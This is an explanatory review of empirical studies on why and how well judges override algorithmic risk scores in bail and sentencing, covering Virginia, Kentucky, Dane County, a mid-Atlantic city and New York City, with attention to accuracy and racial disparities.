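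In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) describes pretrial officers who override the tool's recommendation before a judge sees the case. In *Risk Roulette*, Robson (2024) argues that studies of judges' attitudes overlook the laws and procedures that determine what a judge can do with a score.

### Virginia's experiment with diversion

A judge may also depart from a risk score because she has goals besides preventing crime, even if she knows the facts, trusts the tool and feels no fear. The best evidence for this comes from research on a second Virginia tool, for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. Stevenson and Doleac first reported on it in 2019 and published a revised study in 2024.

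In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Its sentencing commission built a points score to predict who would be convicted of a new felony within three years, and introduced it statewide in July 2002. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the front of the judge's worksheet had a ticked box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This meant probation or another sentence without jail for someone facing a short jail term, and could also mean a shorter stay in jail for someone facing more than a year in prison. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because imposing the ordinary guideline sentence still counted as complying with the guidelines.

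Stevenson and Doleac used the cutoff to measure whether the tick affected sentences. Defendants one point below and one point above the cutoff are much alike, but only those below it have a ticked box, so a sharp difference in their sentences is probably due to the tick. This method, called regression discontinuity, would fail if officials adjusted scores to get the result they wanted. Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of this, such as a sudden change in age, race or criminal record at the cutoff, and found none.

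Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The published study's online appendix has a nearly identical estimate for sentence length, with a wide margin of error (about 2% to 45%). The difference is about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

The recommendation had an effect, but judges followed the advice to divert in only 44% of cases. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the prosecutor and defence often agree on a sentence that the judge then approves, so an "override" in these data may reflect that agreement rather than the judge's own decision.

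The tool also left overall incarceration unchanged. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the diversion rate among eligible defendants was 34% before the tool and 33% after it. Judges seem to have counted an unticked box against the defendant. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the highest fifth.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell, although moving jail time from safer people to riskier ones should have reduced it. In 2019, they estimated that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. In the appendix to the published version, the estimate is 0.8 points and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of their other measures also show no significant change, and the few significant changes are increases.

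The researchers considered several explanations. One was that jail might make high-risk people more likely to reoffend, but they found no sign of this in up to seven years of follow-up. Another was that the tool might be a poor one. Its AUC was low, at 0.579, but a machine-learning model with many more variables, tested under favourable conditions, reached only 0.591, so a better formula would have gained little. The 2019 paper also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which suggests that they did not find them very informative. The remaining explanation concerns the judges' goals, and the evidence for it comes mainly from how they treated young defendants.

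### Youth as a risk and as a reason for mercy

Young people reoffend more, and Virginia's tool gave age a lot of weight. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only nine. Judges, however, have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the grounds that immature and impulsive people are less to blame for what they do. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) call this conflict the "double-edged sword" of youth.

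Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed after 2002 for defendants under 23 and for older defendants, using cases that weren't eligible for the tool to account for other trends. They then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older defendants | Actual | Simulated, with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
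| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

The tool hurt young defendants, but judges' overrides prevented most of the harm it would otherwise have done. The simulated figures depend on what sentences one assumes judges would have given if they had always followed the tool. In the published appendix, alternative assumptions give simulated increases in incarceration of 8 to 16 percentage points, while estimates of the actual increase stay between 4 and 5.

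A separate analysis in the appendix compares defendants who had the same risk score and the same guideline sentence, allowing for differences between judges. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants, and unemployed defendants received sentences about 7% shorter than those of employed ones. Youth and unemployment both raise the score, so judges seem to have discounted points that came from things other than a defendant's conduct. One of Esthappan's judges objected to a bail tool for the same reason, doubting that being out of work or lacking a diploma made anybody dangerous.

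A judge who overrides a risk score may agree with its prediction but use different cutoffs for different defendants. Suppose she thinks it is worse to jail a 20-year-old needlessly than a 45-year-old, so she sets a cutoff of 50% risk of a new felony for the younger man and 20% for the older. She would then give probation to a 20-year-old with a 40% risk and jail a 45-year-old with a 25% risk, even if she knew both risks exactly. A researcher who assumes one cutoff for everybody will count both decisions as mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason.

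Judges may also depart from the scores because they underestimate how strongly age predicts crime, and the Virginia records can't rule this out. The abstract of the 2024 version calls the pattern of overrides only "suggestive of alternative objectives". In a survey of Virginia judges reported in Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), only 29% were very familiar with the tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who doesn't know how much of a high score comes from age can also err in the other direction, by treating a young man's score as if it reflected a bad record.

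Departing from risk scores out of mercy has a drawback. Most of the simulations suggest that if judges had always followed the scores, fewer people would have gone to jail or prison overall, though young defendants would have fared worse. Whether mercy justifies the additional incarceration depends on how much a sentence should reflect what the offender deserves. One compromise, limiting retributivism, sets the minimum and maximum sentence by what the offender deserves and considers risk only within that range. On that view, a 20-year-old's high risk could never justify a sentence above what he deserves, however accurate the prediction.

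### Race in the Virginia results

The tool did not use race, but its results differed by race. Among defendants with the same guideline sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to score as low-risk. Earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores.

Despite this, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed across the state. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before the tool arrived, so a score that also favored harsher sentences for them did not necessarily widen the gap. However, the estimate is imprecise and is compatible with a relative increase of up to about 12% in Black defendants' sentences.

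The result was different in the courts where a ticked box had the largest effect on sentences. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's account of the 2019 version, Black defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to comparable white defendants, and their sentences became 17% longer. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were harsher on them than on white defendants with the same score. This finding covers only some courts and comes from the working paper, so it deserves less confidence than the statewide one.

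Judges' overrides clearly protected young defendants from the tool, but there is no such pattern for Black defendants. In the published appendix, some simulations of full compliance with the tool slightly narrow the racial gap in incarceration, while others widen it by up to about 3 points. In practice, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others with the same score and guideline sentence, though facts missing from the records might explain some of the difference. A different view of what young people deserve can justify leniency towards them, but no accepted aim of punishment justifies a longer sentence because of race.

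### Bail law permits fewer aims

The argument from Virginia is much weaker when applied to bail. A sentencing judge may lawfully consider blame, deterrence and rehabilitation as well as risk. A bail judge is dealing with people whom no court has convicted, so the judge shouldn't consider what punishment they deserve. Rambachan and Ludwig explain that judges in New York City are supposed to base the decision on whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. If judges are legally required to consider only that risk, releasing riskier people while detaining safer ones looks much more like a mistake.

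Bail judges consider more than predicted risk. Those DeMichele and colleagues interviewed also weighed how blameworthy a defendant was. One judge described people repeatedly arrested for being a public nuisance, who score as very high-risk because they keep missing court. She didn't dispute the scores, but she thought holding such people in jail was counterproductive and was inclined to override the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail teenagers and young adults to affect bail decisions too, regardless of the law.

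Bail law also leaves judges a choice about values. All the judges in Esthappan's study cited two legal duties: to protect public safety and to impose the least restrictive conditions that would do so. A risk score is relevant to the first duty, but it doesn't determine how much risk justifies how much restriction, so two judges can follow the law faithfully and still set different cutoffs.

The evidence from bail courts suggests, however, that mercy towards the young doesn't fully explain bail judges' overrides, since the findings of both Angelova and colleagues and Rambachan held up when they accounted for defendants' age. A judge who releases or detains a defendant because of what the defendant deserves may not be making a prediction error, but the law of bail generally doesn't allow decisions on that ground.

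## Whether judges' overrides make decisions more accurate

A judge can have a good reason for departing from a score and still make a worse decision than following the score would have produced. The two strongest studies of whether overrides improve accuracy seem to disagree. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they overrode. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that in Dane County, decisions based on the PSA alone would have imposed bail needlessly more often than the judge did.

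### Sixty-two bail judges and their algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had built its own tool and tested it on local defendants. The tool gives scores from 1 to 6 for missed court dates and for new arrests. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

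Judges there usually decide before the hearing, from a written report. Besides the scores and the recommendation, the report includes facts that the algorithm ignores, such as the defendant's race, address and telephone number, and details of the charge. The hearing is held by video, usually lasts less than five minutes, and almost never includes a prosecutor. The report therefore contains most of what the judge knows, so researchers can see much of the judge's private information, which they usually can't.

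| | Judge released | Judge detained | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended release | 28,208 | 3,784 (harsh overrides) | 12% |
| Algorithm recommended detention | 3,142 (lenient overrides) | 2,721 | 54% |

Judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases overall. They did pay attention to it, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

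On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues gives the details, and the abstract of the journal version, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, has the same main findings.

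The counts in the table help explain the loss. The judges released 31,350 people, and the algorithm would have released 31,992. In effect, the judges jailed 3,784 people from the algorithm's release list and released 3,142 others instead. About 29% of those 3,142 missed court or were rearrested. By a rough calculation, the exchange would have broken even if about 27% of the 3,784 would have done the same if released. But the rate was only about 14% among the people on the list whom the judges did release, so to break even, the judges needed to jail people about twice as risky as that group. The study's estimates imply that only about 10% of the 3,784 would have missed court or been rearrested.

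Angelova and colleagues calculate that following the algorithm, while keeping the judges' release rates the same, would prevent about 300 offences and missed court dates a year. They also point out that releasing everyone would give a misconduct rate of 14.7%, below the judges' 15.9%. But the total number of people who offend or miss court would rise, because about 1,950 more people would be released each year.

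### How firm the finding is

The result depends on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, and on the assumption that judges were trying to prevent misconduct. Angelova and colleagues varied both.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 90% | 69% |
| More flexible line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
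| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Non-white defendants | 80% | 44% |

At least 87% of judges still do worse than the algorithm under a more cautious method, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumes the extreme outcomes for the remaining defendants. When each kind of misconduct is weighted by its cost to society, the share is 91%. Even for missed court dates, which policing affects least, about three-quarters of judges do worse.

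The claim that most judges did worse than chance is much less certain. The estimated share of judges who did so ranges from 20% to 92% across these versions, and even the main estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have got into trouble if released is also doubtful because it implies a rate of only about 9% among the 6,505 people whom judges jailed. Yet 2,721 of them had the highest score for new arrests, and 29% of the people with that score whom judges released did get into trouble. It would be odd if judges had jailed such a low-risk group. The more flexible line implies a rate of about 2%, which is even less believable. Raising the 14.7% estimate by one standard error, to 15.7%, raises the rate for jailed people to about 15%. That correction could remove much of the evidence that judges did worse than chance. But the rate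 among people jailed despite a release recommendation would still be well below the 27% needed for judges to match the algorithm.

Money bail also makes it harder to treat these results as a measure of judges' predictions. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if he pays his bail and as detained if he can't. In 82% of the lenient overrides, the judge had set money bail and the defendant had paid it. Suppose a judge sets bail of $5,000 for ten people with high scores, and only four can pay. Those four releases count as lenient overrides, although the judge treated all ten people alike. Some of what looks like poor prediction may therefore come from releasing people based on whether they can pay, which may have little to do with risk. The algorithm would still sort defendants better, but training judges to predict better might not solve the problem.

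Angelova and colleagues also tested a machine-learning model that used the same facts as the city's tool. It lowered the misconduct rate by only another 0.4 percentage points, and 95% of judges did worse than the model.

### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges were partly stable, so luck alone would not explain them. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half did about 0.7 points worse in the second.

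To find out what the better judges did, the researchers divided the 62 into two groups. The weaker group was made up of judges with at least a 90% chance of having done worse than the algorithm, and the better group was everyone else. The better group therefore includes some judges who probably did worse than the algorithm. On average, the better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

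The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. In hiring, by contrast, a study cited by Angelova and colleagues found that managers who more often overrode test results ended up with worse employees. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with 62 judges and many traits tested, that could be chance.

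Both groups also used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models' decisions produced almost the same misconduct rates. The rates under the real judges did differ, most likely because the two groups used private information differently.

In the report, among defendants with the same score and similar records, judges in the weaker group were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address than someone with an in-state one. In the better group, the gap was 3 points. A violent charge against an adult predicted misconduct better than an out-of-state address, which wasn't a particularly good predictor. Judges in the better group gave the violent charge more weight.

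The increase in harsh overrides after violent cases seems to have come mainly from the weaker judges. These cases were hearings for defendants arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released the defendant, so the case was little evidence about the next defendants or the judge's own past decisions. Release rates still fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, and were back to normal by the fourth. They fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and hardly changed among the better ones, though this difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Misconduct among those still released did not detectably fall.

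In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and what a defendant could afford, and less to race. In their cases, they set money bail 10 percentage points less often, and ordered supervision 13 points more often and drug or alcohol treatment 9 points more often. If supervision or treatment prevents missed court dates and new offences, some of these judges may have lower misconduct rates because they handled released defendants better, even if they were no better at choosing whom to release.

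Pretrial officers can also propose an override before the judge decides. In this city they may do so only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They proposed overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly all of them towards detention. Judges took these proposals seriously. Among defendants with the same score and similar facts, those whose officer had proposed an override were more than 20 percentage points less likely to be released. This held for both groups of judges, so deference to officers probably doesn't explain much of the difference between them.

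### Accuracy and racial fairness went together

Judges might give up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimated the unwarranted disparity between white and non-white defendants in each judge's release decisions, and compared it with the disparity the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate.

About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, and the rest had a larger one. The more accurate judges tended to be fairer. For each additional point in a judge's racial gap, the judge was about 16 points less likely to be in the more accurate group. The more accurate judges generally reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

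Judges' reaction to violent cases suggests one way that overrides can make decisions both less accurate and less fair. After such a case, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Jailing low-risk people from one group adds false positives and widens the racial gap.

### The Dane County trial

In the Dane County experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), case numbers determined which hearings had the PSA. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the court a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the last digit was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and often heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family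 and time in the area.

Ben-Michael and colleagues report how the judge's decisions compared with the PSA's recommendations in the 1,891 cases they analyzed.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose bail | 89 | 70 |
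| Share of cases with disagreement | 30% | 24% |

The judge disagreed with slightly more than 30% of the recommendations he or she had not seen, which is the figure usually cited. When the judge had seen the recommendation, and so could knowingly override it, the figure was about 24%. In those cases the judge rejected 48% of the bail recommendations and 11% of the signature-bond recommendations, close to the 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city.

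Seeing the PSA changed some of the judge's decisions, but the judge gave signature bonds about as often with it as without it (705 times each, out of almost equal numbers of cases). This fits with Ben-Michael and colleagues' finding that errors did not change significantly. Seeing the PSA also did not clearly increase the number of correct lenient overrides.

Following the PSA alone would have been harsher, but whether it would have been worse overall depends on *c*, the weight given to a needless bail order relative to a rearrest. For new arrests, the judge's decisions were clearly better only if *c* is at least 1.78. Below that, the data don't show which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any value the researchers tried. For missed court dates, the PSA alone made significantly more errors in total than the judge, even when a needless bail order and a missed court date counted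 equally. That result may be more relevant to the court's task, since Wisconsin law limits the amount of bail to what is needed to make the defendant appear.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which following the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to follow it only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on, and this brought only a tiny gain.

Llama 3 did no better than the PSA when given only the PSA's inputs and asked for a yes-or-no recommendation on bail. It too was harsher than the judge, and following its recommendations would have led to more needless bail orders. This is weak evidence about current AI, because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and newer models are far more capable. With the same inputs, a newer model would still not know what the judge heard in court, but any model can be made less harsh by telling it to recommend bail only at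 a higher risk.

### Who decided, and what the printout changed

Ben-Michael and colleagues write as if one judge made all the decisions, but the trial probably involved more than one person. In Dane County, officials called commissioners hold these hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) names one of them, Jason Hanson. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in which another person, Asmus, used the PSA. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases, one involving an attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 bail. Asmus called it "a close call" and followed the PSA by ordering a signature bond. So at least two people have made these decisions in the county, which is still very few compared with 62.

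The hearings lasted three to seven minutes, and a prosecutor and a public defender normally attended. According to Greiner and colleagues, the commissioner ordinarily ordered a signature bond if the prosecutor agreed to one, so the prosecutor may in effect have made some of the decisions attributed to the judge. Both lawyers could also see the printout, so the trial measured the effect of giving it to them as well as to the commissioner.

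The printout could also affect defendants through their supervision. When the commissioner referred someone for supervision without choosing a level, pretrial staff used the PSA-based level if the case had a printout and their own judgment if it didn't. Two people with the same signature bond could therefore get different supervision depending on whether their case number was odd or even. If supervision changes behaviour, some of the measured effect (or lack of one) may come from supervision rather than the choice between bail and a signature bond. How much this matters depends on how many people the commissioners referred and how much their supervision differed.

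### The final results

The journal article by Ben-Michael and colleagues appeared in September 2025 but used interim data. The trial's final results had already come out in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary by Griffin, Danser and colleagues. It covers the full 30 months of the trial, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up.

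With more cases, a modest effect on decisions became clear. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the court had the printout and 58% when it did not. Bail of $500 or less replaced most of the lost signature bonds. But new arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant effect on missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or racial fairness.

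Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they call their best guess. One is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County. People with higher missed-court scores missed only slightly more court dates, so following the recommendations more closely couldn't do much good. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would get into trouble on a signature bond but not with bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

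If the second is right, many of the bail orders that Ben-Michael and colleagues count as correct prevented nothing. A more accurate judge would then have better error rates without making the county safer.

According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county planned to start printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020. This was four years before the researchers reported that the PSA had made no difference to outcomes.

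### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the studies treat the cutoff. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues take the PSA's recommendation as it is, including its cutoff. That cutoff was harsher than the judge's, since the PSA recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set bail in 25% of the cases without a printout. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm would have detained about 16% of defendants, and the judges detained 17%.

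A tool can rank people better than a judge and still make more mistakes. Suppose, for example, that 280 of 1,000 defendants would be rearrested if released without bail.

| | Given bail | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 165 | 195 | 360 |
| Tool, giving bail to as many people as the judge | 250 | 155 | 185 | 340 |
| Tool, using its own harsher cutoff | 360 | 230 | 150 | 380 |

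At the judge's bail rate, the tool makes fewer errors of both kinds. At its own cutoff, it makes 65 more false positives than the judge and 20 more errors in total. A researcher using the mid-Atlantic study's method would correctly conclude that the tool is better, and one using the Dane County method would correctly find more needless bail. The county could fix this tool by raising its cutoff, without changing the scoring formula.

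The cutoff may not explain everything, because it is easier to improve on a weak tool than on a good one. The PSA was built for use anywhere in the country and seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County. The mid-Atlantic city's tool used local data and did nearly as well as a machine-learning model.

The people deciding also had different information. Dane County's commissioners heard from lawyers on both sides, while the mid-Atlantic judges mostly worked from a report. If the lawyers supplied useful facts, the commissioners knew more that the score didn't reflect. Even in the mid-Atlantic city, about one judge in ten did better than the algorithm, so a county with only a few commissioners might happen to have good ones.

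The studies also classify money bail differently. The mid-Atlantic study counts a man who pays $300 bail and goes home as released, but the Dane County study counts him as someone the judge treated as high-risk.

A score can help a judge even if her overrides make decisions worse than the score alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. Those participants had less information than a judge has in court, and their predictions had no consequences for anyone. The Dane County trial found no comparable gain from showing the score. The mid-Atlantic city has no comparison group of cases decided without scores, so the judges there may have done worse than their algorithm but better than they would have done without it.

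## What judges' overrides do to racial disparities

A recommendation based only on a score is the same for everyone with that score, but judges may follow it more often for some groups than for others. In the mid-Atlantic city, about two-thirds of judges had a larger racial gap in release decisions than their algorithm would have produced. Studies from Kentucky and New York City examine how such gaps arise.

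### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

Kentucky is a useful test because judges there had a risk score before they had a recommendation. In early 2011, a pretrial officer interviewed each defendant and answered 12 yes-or-no questions about them, which gave a score from 0 to 24. The officer then described the case to a judge by phone and could report the risk level, which was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge decided within minutes, without seeing the defendant.

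On 8 June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, and the scoring stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation covered about 90% of cases, whereas judges had previously released only 32% of defendants without money bail.

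In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) measured the effect in two ways, using more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The first compared decisions before and after the recommendation was introduced. Lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. A general shift toward leniency should have helped both groups, so the extra rise was probably due to the recommendation.

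The second comparison was between defendants just below and just above the cutoff, with scores of about 13 and 14. After the law, those just below it were 13.7 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision. But judges were also told that their risk was "moderate" rather than "high", and fewer of them had an earlier felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the law, when the gap at the cutoff was 6.1 points. Subtracting that gap leaves 7.6 points as the effect of the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient decisions, so this too is an increase of nearly 50%.

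The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may not have asked about before. Albright estimates that judges already consulted it in about 81% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases lowers the effect at the cutoff from 7.6 to 6.2 points.

The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though most of them already knew the risk level, so it probably did more than inform them. The clearest evidence comes from people with no risk factors who faced only a misdemeanor charge. Judges hardly need a tool to see that these people are low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright argues that the legislature's advice protected judges from blame for leniency. The data fit this explanation but can't prove it, because judges may instead have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk is tolerable, or may have disliked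 having to give a reason for an override.

### Why Black defendants in Kentucky gained less

The recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient decisions at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants.

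Black defendants had higher scores on average, so some gap would have appeared even if judges had followed every recommendation. Albright calculates that Black defendants would then have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get a lenient decision. The actual gap across all cases was 9.3 points. The recommendation made judges more lenient towards both groups, but harsh overrides remained more common for Black defendants.

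Most of this difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for all their defendants, whatever their race. The average response was 15 points, and a judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded about 4 points less. Differences in how individual judges treated their own Black and white defendants accounted for much less. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law to a different degree, the racial difference in the effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

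An invented example shows how a racial disparity can arise without any judge treating defendants differently by race. Two judges each have 1,000 low-risk defendants and make lenient decisions for 30% of them, whatever their race. The first judge's defendants are 950 white people and 50 Black people, and the second has 500 of each. After a new recommendation, the first judge's rate rises to 50% for everybody and the second judge's rises to 35% for everybody. Across the two courts, 45% of white defendants and 36% of Black defendants now get lenient decisions, up from 30% for both groups.

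Kentucky's judges are elected, and Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect them less from political criticism in racially mixed places. Judges' experience, contested elections and local crime rates did not explain the pattern. But the link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so some other difference between urban and rural counties may be responsible.

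Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied the same law earlier. By Albright's account, Stevenson also found that judges with more white defendants became more lenient. Once she allowed each court to change in its own way, she found no remaining change in racial disparities. This may be why other researchers cite her study as finding no effect on disparities, even though differences in how courts respond can widen the gap across a state.

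Stevenson also found that the effect faded. According to The Intercept (2020), more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, and Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways". Albright's data end in mid-2013, so the 50% increase applies to the law's first two years. Kentucky replaced its tool with the PSA in July 2013, which makes the later decline harder to interpret.

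### New York City's release recommendations

In New York City, the pretrial release tool's recommendations themselves were almost the same for each racial group. The behavioral design group ideas42 helped the city redesign the tool, partly to reduce racial disparities (ideas42, *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment*, 2021). The new version, introduced in late 2019, scores people from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to return to court, with higher scores meaning a return is more likely. It then recommends release on recognizance (release with no conditions), recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options.

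*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), a report from John Jay College's Data Collaborative for Justice, compared judges' decisions with the assessment's recommendations in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The assessment recommended unconditional release for 88% of people. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanor cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. When the assessment recommended against unconditional release in violent felony cases, judges agreed 96% of the time.

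The racial gap was large in violent felony cases, nearly all of which are still eligible for bail under New York's 2020 reform. The tool recommended unconditional release for 78% of Black, 78% of Hispanic and 77% of white people in these cases. Judges then made these decisions about the people it had recommended:

| Judge's decision | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional release | 43% | 32% | 26% |
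| Supervised release | 28% | 29% | 30% |
| Bail or jail | 29% | 39% | 44% |

Judges used supervised release about equally often for all three groups, so the gap lies almost entirely between unconditional release and bail or jail.

Goh and colleagues then controlled for borough, year, age, gender, housing, access to a phone, and measures of the charge and criminal history. The gap between Black and white people shrank from 17 to 9 points for unconditional release, and from 15 to 6 points for bail or jail. Differences between boroughs therefore can't explain the whole gap, whereas differences between places explained most of the gap in Kentucky. But the study did not account for which judge heard each case, so differences between judges could still explain some of the remaining gap.

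Facts missing from the data may matter too. The researchers had only broad groups of charges, one of which combined robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping. They had no information on the strength of the evidence or what the prosecutor asked for. They also couldn't tell whether judges had looked at the recommendation, so some of these departures may be decisions judges would have made anyway, rather than deliberate rejections of the tool's advice.

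Judges' decisions in gun cases suggest that they considered more than whether people would come to court. Judges followed a recommendation for unconditional release in 48% of violent felony assault cases but only 11% of firearm and weapons cases. Yet an earlier study by the same research center found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to come to court. New York law gives judges mixed instructions. It does not let them set bail because they think someone is dangerous, but since 2022 it has required them to consider any history of using or possessing a gun and whether the alleged crime involved serious harm.

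Goh and colleagues conclude that judges "overrated" criminal history and unstable housing, which the score already includes. That conclusion may be too strong. Everyone in the comparison was recommended for unconditional release, but not all of them had the perfect score of 25, and people with lower scores miss court more often. A judge who accepts the score but tolerates less risk would also be harsher on people with past warrants. But that judge would have to tolerate very little risk. Among released people with a perfect score, 96% attended every court date, but judges gave unconditional release to only 39% of people with that score in violent felony cases.

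### The same score and the same true risk

The New York report compares people with the same recommendation and similar records, not the same true risk, so it can miss part of an unwarranted disparity. Suppose judges overestimate the risk posed by defendants with unstable housing, and Black defendants more often lack stable housing. Comparing only people with the same housing then hides the part of the disparity caused by the judges' mistake.

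Arnold and colleagues avoided this problem by using their estimates of each racial group's average risk. In an invented example, a court handles 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants, and researchers estimate that 200 of the white defendants and 300 of the Black defendants would get into trouble if released.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, out of all 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 725 (72.5%) |
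| Released and stayed out of trouble | 680 of 800 (85%) | 560 of 700 (80%) |
| Released and got into trouble | 120 of 200 (60%) | 165 of 300 (55%) |

Researchers can count every released person and see what happened to them, but the totals of 800, 700, 200 and 300 come from estimates of average risk. The overall gap in release rates is 7.5 percentage points. Among people who would have behaved the same way, the gap is 5 points, so two-thirds of the overall gap is unwarranted. The other third reflects the difference in average risk.

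In the New York City data, judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. At least 4.2 points of this gap was unwarranted, meaning that differences in true risk did not explain it. The usual method of comparing people with similar charges and criminal histories would have lowered that estimate to 3.5 points, hiding some of the disparity. About 87% of judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same true risk. This disparity was larger among stricter judges, judges who had fewer Black defendants, and judges who were not new to the job.

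Arnold and colleagues found evidence of two causes of racial disparities in judges' decisions. One was racial bias, meaning that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard or had mistaken beliefs about them. The other was statistical discrimination, in which a judge who knows little about a person relies on the average risk of the person's group. Even if the judge has the average right, this leads the judge to treat harmless members of the higher-risk group too harshly.

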